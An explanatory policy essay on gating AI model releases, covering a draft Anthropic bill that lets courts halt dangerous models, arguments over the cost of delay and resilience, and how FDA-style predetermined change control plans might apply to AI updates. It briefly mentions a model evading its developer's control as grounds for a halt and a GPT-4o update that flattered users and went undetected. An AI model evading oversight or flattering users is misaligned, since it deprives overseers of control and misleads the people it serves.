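Under the October draft, the danger had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would have to consider how a ban would hurt the developer, users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI feared that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least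 bothersome audits. He also called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier developers had done, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, argued that a court is needed because the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi replies that the government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, because some harms can't be undone. He adds that an incident like the Hugging Face breach, with no deaths or huge losses, would not have met the draft bill's threshold.

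Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved, having lost two models because of a letter that gave no specifics. But the draft puts the whole burden of proof on the government before anyone has been hurt, and it is hard to prove that harm is "imminent" from a model criminals haven't used yet. A better arrangement would let the government hold a model for perhaps ten days while a court decides whether to continue the hold. A mistaken hold would then last ten days at most, compared with about 19 for Fable 5.

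Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording on state laws and was still working on its standards for evaluators. The draft had strengths, such as letting a court halt internal use. Amodei's November principles go well beyond the draft, although thezvi doubts that the required audits would have real force. Congress had not passed a federal AI law by the November election. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) suggest in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that states may act faster than the new Congress.

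### The cost of waiting

A delay does the most harm when a model helps defenders more than attackers. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as better at finding and fixing flaws than at reliably carrying out complete attacks. If that was right, each week of restricted access set security teams back more than it did criminals.

Holding a model back achieves little when people can get a similar one elsewhere, as companies often argue. But users also lose less from the delay, because they can use the other model. Most of the remaining loss falls on the company that waits. A rival's release therefore strengthens the case for release more from the company's standpoint than from society's, unless the rival's safeguards are worse and customers who switch become more dangerous or less safe.

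AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* makes a broader version of this argument. Nuclear controls were at least partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and the essay estimates that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. To keep dangerous abilities scarce for longer, a government would need ever wider powers over open weights, API access and perhaps research.

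The essay calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The order against Fable 5 arguably did all three. A vetting law passed by Congress would still do the first two, so it would need a strong justification, but voters could hold someone responsible for it. The essay describes voluntary testing before release as a fairly modest step that could give defenders more time.

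In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue that society should put most of its effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. RAND (2026) defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For software, that could mean patching faster, keeping offline backups and rehearsing how to run a hospital when its network is down. These precautions would help against every capable model, including those whose developers skip reviews, which Kapoor and colleagues expect to remain widely available.

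They don't treat slow institutions as fixed, either. If clinical trials hold up AI-designed drugs, they want to know how to make the trials faster. A company or government could ask the same about its release gates. Completing the same review in two weeks instead of six would reduce the conflict between safety and speed.

Their own premises also provide the best argument for keeping a gate. They think organisations change slowly, and *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* accepts that an attacker doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Defenders therefore need a head start, and Project Glasswing showed how slowly they can patch even serious flaws.

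A delay of a few months is worthwhile if defenders use it to make the release safer. A 60-day hold does this if maintainers fix 500 serious flaws in that time, but it mostly postpones the harm if officials only reread test scores. Resilience is therefore a reason to make a gate depend on what defenders have finished, with a time limit in case they never finish.

### Approving later changes in advance

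The FDA has a way to keep a strict gate without repeating the whole review for each improvement. A company that sells medical software normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This suits a hip implant better than an AI system, which may improve each time its maker retrains it. In December 2022, Congress authorised predetermined change control plans, and in December 2024 the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI devices. The company submits the plan together with the device, and the FDA reviews both. A plan has three parts:

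- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the company intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it against set criteria and deliver the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

Suppose a program that looks for strokes on brain scans catches 90% of them and raises a false alarm on 10% of healthy scans. Its plan allows retraining for a new make of scanner if the new version does at least as well on both measures with 1,000 scans it has never seen. A version that catches 93% with 9% false alarms can go to hospitals without another FDA review, but one that catches 95% with 13% false alarms can't. The company would need a new review to have the program look for tumours as well, because every change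 under a plan has to stay within the device's intended use. It would generally need one to change the plan itself, too.

The gate stays rigid while the product changes. The company still runs the tests and judges the results, but it can't rewrite the criteria when a version fails, which deals with much of the problem of self-review.

Some changes to a general-purpose model would suit this arrangement and others wouldn't:

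| Change | Could a plan approve it in advance? | A check the plan could require |
|---|---|---|
| Retuning a filter to block fewer harmless requests | Yes | The filter stops as many attacks as before, including new ones by outside testers |
| Admitting 500 more vetted organisations | Yes | Staff have explained every serious alert from the previous stage and can monitor the extra work |
| Another round of post-training | Partly | The model stays within set limits compared with the last fully reviewed version |
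| Letting an agent act without a person's approval | Only for narrow tasks | The agent can't reach systems outside the task |
| A new base model, or publishing the weights | No | A full review |

The main obstacle is that a general-purpose model has no single intended use. A stroke program that begins writing software is clearly outside its plan, but a chatbot can gain that ability without any visible change in purpose. A chatbot's plan would have to set limits on abilities, and a company can only check the abilities it has thought to test. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 would probably have passed review under such a plan, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery.

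Medical software is also easier to test. Doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had a stroke, and the patient isn't trying to fool the program. Someone attacking an AI system looks for whatever the test left out, so a fixed set of harmful requests would soon be out of date. The plan would need to specify how testers choose new attacks and how much effort they make, but not the attacks themselves.

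Good results before release can mislead, even in medicine. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in internal validation but badly in hospitals. A release plan for an AI model should therefore include checks on how the model performs in real use and specify which results would trigger a rollback.

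A plan also needs someone other than the developer to approve and enforce it. No US agency has that role for general-purpose models. The six companies that signed the September accord have promised to hire outside auditors, but the accord creates no new legal requirements (Infosecurity Magazine, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A company could still give its auditor a change plan before launch and publish the parts that wouldn't help attackers. Breaking the plan would be legal, but the company would find it hard to do so unnoticed.
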